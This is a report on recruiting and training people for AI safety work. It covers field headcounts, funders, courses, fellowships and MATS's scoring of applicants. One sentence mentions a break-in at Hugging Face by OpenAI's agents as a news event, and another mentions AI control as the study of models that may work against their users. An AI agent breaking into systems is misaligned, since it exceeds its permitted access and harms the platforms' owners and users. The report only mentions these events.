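# Recruiting and training people for AI safety work, and raising public concern about AI risk

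## What the AI safety field is and how it has grown

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Some people in the field test models for dangerous abilities or study what goes on inside them. Others draft regulation or run the organisations that employ the researchers. Many entered the field because they worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Some work at frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. The rest work mostly at nonprofits, universities and government bodies.

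Field-building means enlarging or improving a field by recruiting, training, funding or connecting people, rather than doing its research. Established sciences get most of their recruits from university departments. AI safety had almost no departments of its own, so its early members set up courses, fellowships and funds.

The usual argument for having scarce AI safety researchers spend time recruiting others is the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (the field's largest funder, formerly Open Philanthropy), makes it in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Suppose a researcher can either do some research or spend the same time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for life. If the friend agrees, the researcher has nearly doubled their lifetime contribution. The argument assumes that people can be persuaded and that the research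 forgone was not worth more.

Bergal has survey evidence for the first premise. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. But the survey covered only people who had stayed or looked promising, so it doesn't measure how many others went through the same groups and did nothing further. The evidence for the second premise is mostly opinion. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical research group, told Bergal it was very unclear whether Redwood's approach or that of the training programme MATS had done more for technical safety research. Bergal also grants that recruiting can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting the ideas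 or empowering people who make things worse. She thinks the overall effect is clearly positive but doesn't argue this in detail.

The argument for raising public concern is that companies can ignore safety techniques, and governments can decline to require them, unless someone with power over those companies and governments wants the techniques used. On this view, having more researchers does not help much if nobody has to use what they find.

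### From forums to institutions

For its first decade or so, the field consisted of a few institutes and some online forums, most importantly LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. One person who was around in 2015 recalls at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017.

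Training programmes for newcomers, such as AI Safety Camp, began to appear in 2018. In 2021 Stanford students started MATS, now one of the best-known research fellowships, and reading groups at Cambridge grew into BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026.

The makeup of the field changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the roughly 115 safety organisations that Stephen McAleese listed in 2025, about 50 started in 2023 or later. These newer organisations include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body and the largest employer on the list, and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. MIRI appears on the list twice, as a technical research organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation that started the same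 year.

### How many people work in it

McAleese has estimated the size of the field twice. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put it at about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one), with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and similar work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100, including 600 in technical work.

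McAleese made both counts by listing the organisations, estimating the number of staff at each, and adding up the estimates. In 2022 McAleese used staff web pages, answers from employees, publication records and LinkedIn. In 2025 McAleese again used team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the estimate for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
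|---|---|---|---|
| All full-time equivalents (McAleese) | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Safety papers at three main conferences | 48 | 744 | 149% |

The 71% is the least reliable of the headcount growth rates. The 2022 figure covered researchers, while the 2025 list also includes advocacy groups and 50 people at the European AI Office, so part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of staff. McAleese's own fitted curves give slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, so the curves include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This overstates the early headcounts and understates growth. For technical work, though, the various methods give similar rates, between 21% and 28% a year.

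The counts leave out academics who work on safety without calling it that. They also seem to undercount staff at frontier companies. The technical list gives 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter thought the DeepMind team had already passed 40. Parmy Olson's rough count for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), was also small enough that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The counts also err in the other direction. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed as having 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

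On balance, the count is probably too low. Another commenter on the 2025 analysis noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising, because each new search finds people who had already been working in the field for years. The commenter inferred that the technical figure was 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from the change of model.

BlueDot's figures are higher. Its *Startup studio* post, written when BlueDot Impact had five staff, put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said on BlueDot's podcast that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot gives no method for either figure. It probably counts more widely than McAleese, whose estimate a year earlier was 1,100, since it is hard to believe that the field roughly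 doubled in a year. Raising 1,100 by the 50 to 100% that the commenter suggested, then adding a year's growth at 21 to 40%, gives 2,000 to 3,100. The two estimates may well be consistent, and a figure in the low thousands for late 2026 seems safe.

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 through mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, growing about 58% a year.

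Most of this growth happened outside the organisations McAleese counts. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder; in 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text could be checked did, or 16%. Many of the authors are presumably machine-learning academics who moved towards the subject without taking a safety course or fellowship. The label is also broad enough to cover 298 papers on adversarial robustness (keeping models reliable when someone feeds them hostile inputs), a topic that matters to people with no interest in existential risk. Much of the dedicated organisations' work does not appear at conferences, because a lot of safety research comes out as reports, preprints and blog posts. For example, only nine of the papers concern AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be working against its users.

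### Who pays

Funding has grown faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be a sixfold rise in two years. Bergal's team, which funds training and recruitment, gave away over $150 million in 2025.

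Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the others. Its estimates for 2026 are about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; $200 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors; about $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation; and $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn and now also Dustin Moskovitz. These are best guesses, and some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another. Coefficient Giving still accounts for a little over half of the total, and Moskovitz is one of its two main donors as well. A field this dependent on one funder can grow or shrink quickly when that funder changes its plans. An earlier edition of the bulletin noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for years, and that AI's new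 prominence had not yet brought in many new donors.

Coefficient Giving recently made two large training grants, $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot in 2025 and $50 million over two years to Kairos in 2026. Kairos had three staff in January 2026. It supports university groups and runs workshops and SPAR, a part-time online programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors (Kairos, 2026). A conservative search of its records found around 80 past participants in full-time jobs at core safety organisations after roughly two years. At that rate, the $50 million grant would cost over $600,000 per job, so it makes sense only if Kairos places far more people than before, or if its other plans, such as an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of candidates, prove valuable on their own. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too much, and another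 asked whether people trained there would end up helping AI companies move faster.

AI companies themselves now pay for training. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, computing resources and mentors from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers its fellows in the United States $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, a total of about $125,000 a person. Not all of this training is in safety, since Anthropic's programme has separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems, which are skills used to make models more capable.

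Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal for Coefficient Giving.

### From first contact to a job

Field-builders tend to picture a career in AI safety as a sequence. A person hears about the problem, then takes a part-time introductory course that lasts several weeks and teaches the arguments and main research areas. They then do a research fellowship, usually about three months long, in which they work on a project under an experienced mentor, and after that they get a job.

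Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, roughly followed this sequence. He read LessWrong in high school, helped run a student group during his physics doctorate in Queensland, took an early online safety course, failed to get into two research institutes, and joined the MATS pilot. He then sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and the team invited him to join. Other careers in Bergal's collection skipped steps or depended on a chance conversation at a retreat, so the sequence is a simplification, but it is useful for seeing where people drop out.

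In an invented example, a video about AI risk reaches 100,000 people. Of them, 2% finish an introductory course, 10% of those win a place on a fellowship, and 60% of the fellows find a job in the field. That gives 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 120 new workers, or about one viewer in 800. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of the first three numbers doubles the outcome, so a field-builder should work on whichever is cheapest to increase.

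That holds only while there are jobs. Absorption capacity is the number of newcomers whom existing organisations can hire and supervise in a given period, and a shortage of mentors is one of its limits. If that capacity is 120 in the invented example, doubling the audience and the fellowship places would produce 400 fellows instead of 200 for the same 120 jobs, leaving 280 trained people without a job instead of 80. The real job market already shows some strain. One organisation said it had received 670 applications for a single position, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Yet posts stay open for months, partly because organisations increasingly want generalists, who do operations, programme management, communications or similar work, while most fellowships train researchers.

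Programmes usually report their success as a placement rate, the share of former participants who work in AI safety at a stated later date. In the example, this rate falls from 60% to 30% even though the teaching is no worse. A high rate can also mislead, because a selective programme may admit people who would have found such work anyway. Funders want to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. One way to estimate it is to follow near-miss applicants, those rejected with scores just below the cut-off, and see how many still enter the field.

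### Workers and the public

Recruitment and public campaigns about AI risk often use the same books and videos, but recruitment needs to change a few people a great deal, while a public campaign needs to make millions of people slightly more concerned. A hundred good research managers would transform a field of two or three thousand people, though they would be too few to affect an opinion poll. Most of the people a public campaign reaches will never work on AI, and the campaign has achieved little until a legislature or a company acts differently as a result.

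Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but politicians respond more to salience, which is how high people rank an issue against other issues. What alarmed people do depends on efficacy, their belief that an effective response to the threat exists and that they can carry it out. An alarmed computer science graduate can apply for a fellowship, but it is much less obvious what a nurse or a retired teacher can do.

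Recruiting and training people for AI safety work and raising public concern about AI risk reinforce each other. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months in 2026. Many applicants told Kairos that news events had prompted them to apply, including the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Strong applications also increased, though more slowly than the total.

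## How newcomers are found and given a first course

Someone who starts to worry about AI after a news story or a video can join a student group, go to a short workshop, take an online course or ask for career advice. These routes overlap. For example, some student groups teach BlueDot Impact's courses. All four routes lead towards the same few fellowships and employers.

### University groups and workshops

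Some of the best-known university groups, including those at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, began with students reading papers together. Groups typically offer new members a weekly two-hour discussion in a study room. Organisers don't have to write a syllabus, because BlueDot Impact lets local groups use its discussion documents, course software and facilitator training. Organisers hope the keenest members will go on to a workshop, a research programme such as SPAR, or a job. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups, says it is not uncommon for very able students to go from vague interest to full-time work in 6 to 12 months, but it doesn't say how many do.

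Kairos's Pathfinder programme supports the students who run the groups. Coefficient Giving funded these groups directly until it handed the job to Kairos in 2025. According to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group gets $500 to start with, then a longer-term budget that the organisers draft with a mentor. The mentor has run a group before and talks to the organisers regularly. The money pays for meals, rooms and merchandise, and some graduate students also receive a stipend.

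By autumn 2025 Kairos reported nearly 100 groups, up from a few dozen, and more than $1.4 million in grants, or very roughly $14,000 a group. In 2026 it reported that the number of organisers in the programme had grown from 15 a semester to over 100. Kairos took over organisers whom Coefficient Giving was already funding, which probably accounts for some of that growth.

Even so, only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have a group, by the Seeding Initiative's count. Its organisers think many students could start one but have never considered it, or are put off by the work and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. With money from Kairos, they ask for referrals, talk to possible founders for 20 minutes, and offer to do some of the early organising.

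Short in-person workshops are for people who are further along. In 2026 Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, which runs such workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, and planned six of them between June and November, each for about 30 people. Kairos considers the workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already heard the arguments into full-time work in these fields, though it doesn't compare them with other methods. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* was similar, and brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days in late summer 2026. Participants read primary sources, debated positions assigned by staff, and met people working in the field. Each also drafted a career memo with options, open questions and next steps.

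### A BlueDot course

Most people who study with BlueDot Impact begin with a free 25-hour online course about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* lists three intended audiences: experts in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills; people heading for technical or governance roles; and newcomers willing to make a large change in their lives. Recent participants have also included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. People who know nothing about the subject can take a 90-minute course first.

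Participants can take the 25-hour course over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, they spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with a facilitator and about eight others. The early units cover what drives AI progress and whether AI might speed up its own development. Participants then map the ways AI could cause severe harm and choose one to study closely, such as a small group seizing power or an engineered pandemic. After that, they study three layers of defence: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous abilities, and withstanding the harm if the first two fail.

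A facilitator's guide published by BlueDot Impact in August 2026 describes how one experienced facilitator runs the calls. Two days beforehand, the facilitator reminds everyone to do the reading and asks which part of the exercise each person is preparing, so that the group covers more of it. The facilitator also writes out answers in advance, which makes it easier to challenge weak ones. People keep their cameras on, and anyone who talks for more than a minute or two gets a signal to finish. Participants who turn up unprepared have to reschedule. The facilitator used to let them listen in silence, but found that this disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared the next time too.

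After this course, participants usually specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a 30-hour course in the same format for people who already know roughly how language models are trained. Its graduates can apply for a project sprint, where they spend another 30 hours producing a small piece of research or engineering with weekly help from an expert. They can then show this work when they apply for a fellowship. BlueDot also looks for promising people during the course and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leads.

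Small grants keep some of these projects going. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing to test models or repeat published experiments. BlueDot then raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and later to $20,000. It now also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

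BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, so more than half of its 10,000 or more participants have taken a course since the start of 2025. Automation made much of this growth possible. In 2022, two staff spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then spent three months on logistics. By 2024, the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one person's time. BlueDot also replaced its last-minute volunteers with paid or part-time teaching fellows who each lead five to ten groups.

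### What became of the 2022 class

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without explaining the figure, but it has published a fuller account of one early class. *2022 AI alignment course impact*, written by Dewi Erwan in May 2024, reports that the course had 450 applicants and that BlueDot offered places to 342 of them, at a cost of about £440 a student. Staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they applied. In early 2024 staff searched for each person online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working on it roughly full-time.

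| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety in 2022 | 18 | 5.3% |
| Redirected | 20 | 5.8% |
| Accelerated | 85 | 24.9% |
| Working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36.0% |

BlueDot gives the final share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The 342 are people who received an offer, and BlueDot kept such poor attendance records in 2022 that it can only guess how many took part. If many didn't, the share among participants could be higher or lower.

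The 20 redirected people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. The 85 accelerated people already wanted one and had tentative plans, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them into useful roles sooner and making them better at the work. The two groups should be assessed separately because a redirected person's whole career in the field can be credited to the course, but for an accelerated person, only the time saved and any improvement in their work can be.

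If each person has T years of useful work ahead, and the course brought in 20 new recruits and helped the other 85 people start *a* years earlier, it added 20T + 85*a* years of work, ignoring any improvement in quality. If T is 10 and *a* is six months, that is 200 + 42.5, or about 240 years. Treating all 105 people as new recruits would give 1,050 years, more than four times as many. If only the next three years matter, because AGI will arrive by then, the total is 60 + 42.5 years, and acceleration accounts for two-fifths of the benefit instead of under a fifth. So people who expect AGI soon have reason to care more about speeding up those who were coming anyway.

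The cost per recruit also depends on whom you count. The course cost about £150,000, at £440 for each of 342 places. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 for each person whose career it redirected, which is still cheap for a career.

The two groups are not clearly separated, though. Some of the 20 had not done any career planning, and all had applied for a course on AI alignment, so a few might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot claims in one place that "most" of the 20 would otherwise be doing something else, and in its conclusion that all 20 would. Conversely, some of the 85 might have given up their tentative plans without the course.

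### Career advice

80,000 Hours tries to move people into jobs where they can do the most good. Its staff give one-to-one advice, introduce people to specialists, suggest candidates to employers, and run a job board. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as able, altruistic English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45. The website is mostly for the younger end of that range, while the advisers try to cover all of it. A student might leave a call with a reading list and a course to apply for, while an experienced manager might get an introduction to someone who is hiring.

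80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people on global health, farm animals and other causes. In April 2025 it decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) justified this by arguing that AGI might arrive within a decade and that laws and norms for it were still unsettled. Old articles on other subjects would stay online, but staff would write few new ones. The organisation admitted that other causes would suffer and called the decision a bet. Some longtime supporters would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with the broader service left intact.

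The job board changed more slowly, because listing a job in global health takes little time away from finding jobs in AI. In July 2026, its manager stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that experienced people would do more good by working on AI, even though progress is easier in the other areas. The board still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly in the hope that people will learn skills there and later use them in AI.

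About 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs since the 2025 change, so the manager did not expect to lose many of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who wanted other kinds of work may already have left, and users can click only on the jobs the board lists.

### Students or professionals, researchers or others

Younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things, as 80,000 Hours notes, while older people can often contribute sooner. How much the delay with younger people matters depends on how soon AI becomes very powerful. When Kairos started in 2024, its staff worried that students would not be useful in time. They thought even the best students would need one to three years, and they considered redirecting much of their work.

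Kairos now puts the figure at five to nine months and is expanding its work with students. It thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. But the estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so it is weak evidence about the typical student. Dropping out may also be a serious personal risk for that student.

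Comparing only how soon recruits can start work understates the case for recruiting experienced people. A good manager can supervise others, which lets the field take on more people, while a new graduate needs supervision. Kairos also plans workshops for mid-career people, so the disagreement is mostly about how much recruiting should focus on each group.

There is less disagreement that the field has leaned too far towards researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders* traces this to the academics and technology workers who started effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and the related rationalist movement around LessWrong. They admired lone thinkers with original ideas more than people who could build and run organisations, and outlets such as the 80,000 Hours podcast mostly featured researchers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyulasturker also reports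 a common view that the training pipeline is geared too much towards researchers. In 2026 Kairos helped start a residency for generalists, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders.

*Now what?* points out that if everybody followed the multiplier argument and recruited others, nobody would be left to do the work itself. This is an argument for balancing field-building with direct work, and a few more good organisers seem unlikely to upset that balance when 6,000 people applied to SPAR in one round.

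### Believers or a wider public

Many of the field's courses and advisers look for people who take existential risk seriously. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that defining AI safety partly by this concern may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Kasirzadeh argues more broadly in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on existential risk sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems, and can make practical lawmakers suspect that the risks are science fiction. The conference figures support part of this, since most recent AI safety papers have no traceable link to the field's own organisations or funders.

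One reply is that a wider definition would make the term useless. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that people worried about deepfakes should just talk about deepfakes. That is a fair point about the term, but it doesn't settle whom a course should admit.

80,000 Hours has a better argument for selecting committed people. It thinks staying focused on doing good is especially important in jobs where a person can do a lot of accidental harm, such as those at AI companies. A capable recruit who cares mainly about the salary or the technology might help build more dangerous models. This argument applies much less to an accountant at a safety nonprofit or a security engineer whose work is easy to check.

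BlueDot Impact's growth target is also a reason to recruit from a wider public. It wants the field to grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. If its courses redirected people at the 2022 rate of 5.8%, it would have to teach about 1.7 million people to add the other 98,000. Even if everyone the courses accelerated were counted too, it would have to teach over 300,000. Neither seems possible if recruits must first accept a particular philosophy.

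A political movement needs still more people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the technical, existential-risk community warned of the danger before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. One reader objected that the article confused AI safety with the broader field of AI governance. The objection has some merit, because a person can be valuable to a coalition without being suited to a research job.

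### The influence of effective altruism

Effective altruists made the first serious efforts to build the field, and critics say this narrowed its membership and ideas. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions spread a shared set of ideas among newcomers. Shazeda Ahmed, presenting the research at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argued that outsiders can't judge this community's claims to knowledge until they understand how it combines them with moral convictions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

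The field's defenders can answer that hardly anyone else was building it. Guneyulasturker thinks effective altruists did a pretty good job overall, despite the bias towards researchers. Recruiters have also separated AI safety from effective altruism to some extent. Pathfinder funds only AI safety and policy groups, and refers effective altruism groups to other funders. 80,000 Hours still considers itself part of effective altruism but says its audience is much wider. BlueDot, whose founders ran the 2022 course while working for an effective altruism group in Cambridge, now tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CVs. Its product manager, Li-Lian Ang, discussed its efforts against elitism and echo chambers in Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025).

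None of these organisations has published figures showing whether its recruits have become more varied. Formal ties to effective altruism have clearly loosened, but prestige still matters a lot. BlueDot's technical course seeks early-career people from "a top university", and the Seeding Initiative's list of 36 priority campuses includes Duke, Penn, Howard, Spelman and Penn State but no community colleges.

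## How research fellowships select and train people

Someone who has just finished an introductory course usually knows the main research problems but has never worked on one. A research fellowship provides that experience. Applicants send a CV and essays, take tests, and may interview with a mentor. Those who get in spend the first week or two settling on a question, then run experiments or write, and meet their mentor about once a week. They finish with a paper, blog post or poster they can show employers.

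### The main designs

Programmes differ most in how much of a person's time they take and whether they pay for it.

| Programme | Length | Format and place | Pay | Size | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months | Part-time, online | Usually none | Small teams, dozens of projects | The person who proposed the project leads the team |
| SPAR | About 3 months | Part-time, online | None | About 300 in one recent round | A research mentor for each project |
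| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | Full-time, London | Travel and housing | About 30 | Teaching assistants |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then often 6 to 12 months | Full-time, mostly Berkeley or London | Stipend, housing, meals and travel | 120 | A mentor and a research manager |
| GovAI | 3 months | Full-time, London | Stipend | A few dozen a year | A policy researcher |
| Horizon | Up to 2 years | Full-time, Washington | Salary | A few dozen a year | The office where the fellow works |

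AI Safety Camp and SPAR are cheap to run, and students and people with jobs can fit them around their other commitments. SPAR needs no housing or offices, which is partly why it could take about three times as many people as MATS. But a participant who works ten hours a week for 12 weeks does only 120 hours of research, compared with 480 for a MATS fellow. SPAR lets mentors choose participants by their own criteria. Technical mentors typically want strong coding and a feel for how models behave, while policy mentors want good writing.

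ARENA is closer to a school. Participants work through programming exercises in pairs, learning to train language models, examine their internals and test their behaviour. They finish with a short project of their own. Other programmes test for these engineering skills, so ARENA can be useful preparation for them. One MATS alumnus who went to ARENA afterwards would have preferred to do MATS a year later, with the extra skills.

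The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a fellowship much like MATS, except that the project is usually policy research. Fellows in the Horizon Fellowship receive some training and then work in a US federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, where they learn about policymaking by taking part in it instead of doing a research project.

*Applying to MATS* (2026) lists a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for summer fellows. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS has raised these to $19,200 and $24,000. Over 12 weeks, the new stipend comes to $1,600 a week, well below the $3,850 that Anthropic pays its American fellows, though MATS also provides a room and food. Higher pay may not attract many more of the kind of people who already apply, since 30% of alumni in a 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend. Pay probably matters more to people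 with a mortgage or children.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The fullest account of how any of these programmes selects people is an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Its figures are probably genuine, because the site uses application records and mentors' private ratings that normally only MATS would hold, and because the figures fit what MATS has published. The site lists 126 offers, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 places. The implied acceptance rate of 5.7% is within the 4 to 7% that MATS gives applicants. The site's commentary is less reliable, since much of it appears to be machine-written and it sometimes contradicts the tables beside it.

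In earlier rounds, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS first reviewed all applicants centrally. The site lists how many applicants passed each step.

| Step | People left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 40% |
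| Got a work test, interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose broad tracks, such as empirical research (experiments on AI models), theory, or policy and strategy. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short and suggested which streams might suit each person. The site's review of the process found that mentors almost never wanted someone the model had recommended rejecting from a stream, but they ranked only about 3% of those it had recommended.

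A language model then graded the remaining applicants against written rubrics, and this step eliminated the most people. According to the site's summary, about 600 went on to mentors. That is close to the 638 in the empirical track, but the total across all tracks was 804. MATS had therefore eliminated 64% of applicants before any mentor considered them, mostly because of the language model's grades. MATS does not let applicants use language models to write their answers unless a test allows it, and it checked the answers with an AI-text detector.

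The 804 then applied to particular streams. Mentors read their answers, set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list.

MATS made offers to 3.8% of the people who chose its policy and strategy track (17 of 445), compared with 6.4% in the empirical track, although many people chose more than one track. It scored policy applicants on analytical communication instead of technical skill.

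### The scoring formula

For the empirical track, MATS's formula combined the grades into a composite score from 0 to 4:

Composite = 0.50 × (research skill × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it is distant.

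A hypothetical physicist has published well in an adjacent area and writes excellent software, but has trained few models. The physicist's grades are 3 for research skill, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.8. The composite is 0.50 × (3 × 0.85) + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.71.

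That would make the physicist a fairly typical candidate at the mentor stage, where the median was 2.71 among empirical applicants who took an optional test and 2.39 among those who did not. The same grades would give 2.93 with directly relevant research and 2.33 with distant research. Moving from adjacent to directly relevant research would add 0.23, more than the 0.18 from raising machine-learning engineering by one grade. The formula therefore favours people who have already done directly relevant research.

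MATS set the weights in its formula by judgment. The site also gives the weights that would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 applicants: 57% for research skill, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine-learning engineering, which has a weight of 17.5% in the formula. The technical grades probably overlap, so the 0% is weak evidence that mentors don't care about machine-learning engineering. The new weights predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than the old ones, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

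No single weighting of applicants' skills would suit every mentor. Mentors in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, cared most about research skill and mathematics, while those working on AI control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

### Whether the scores pick the right people

According to the site's comparison of applicants who reached mentor review, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher composite score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The figure for the whole empirical pool is 82%, but that is mostly because people with low scores rarely reached a mentor.

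The site recommends rejecting the lowest-scoring 30 to 40% of those who reach mentors, because they "essentially never get ranked". But its own table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 7% of the next tenth and 30% of the one after that. By those figures, rejecting the bottom 30% would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked, about a quarter.

Some of these low scorers had probably come in by other routes. MATS let 14 people through because of their coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest candidates who had got through in the normal way. Another 14 had failed the central review but had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection. Mentors, mostly Nanda, ranked 57% of them. The rubric would have excluded people whom an experienced mentor wanted, but Nanda already knew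 their work, so the rankings don't prove that they were better than the people with higher scores.

A separate test of research taste, or judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, gave mentors some new information. Applicants read about a fictional research problem, proposed explanations and decided what to investigate next. The results had almost no correlation with the composite, but mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for cheating with AI. Those 24 scored as high on average as applicants in the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them.

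All of this evidence concerns whether the scores predict whom mentors will choose. Predicting who will do good research is more important, but the evidence that the scores do so is weaker. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the composite score correlated at only 0.05 with their results on it.

In three earlier rounds, a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings of fellows during the programme were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. These results don't quite justify the site's conclusion that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Weak coders who got in usually had some other strength to make up for it. The test might still be good at screening out people who cannot code at all, even if it is useless for comparing fellows.

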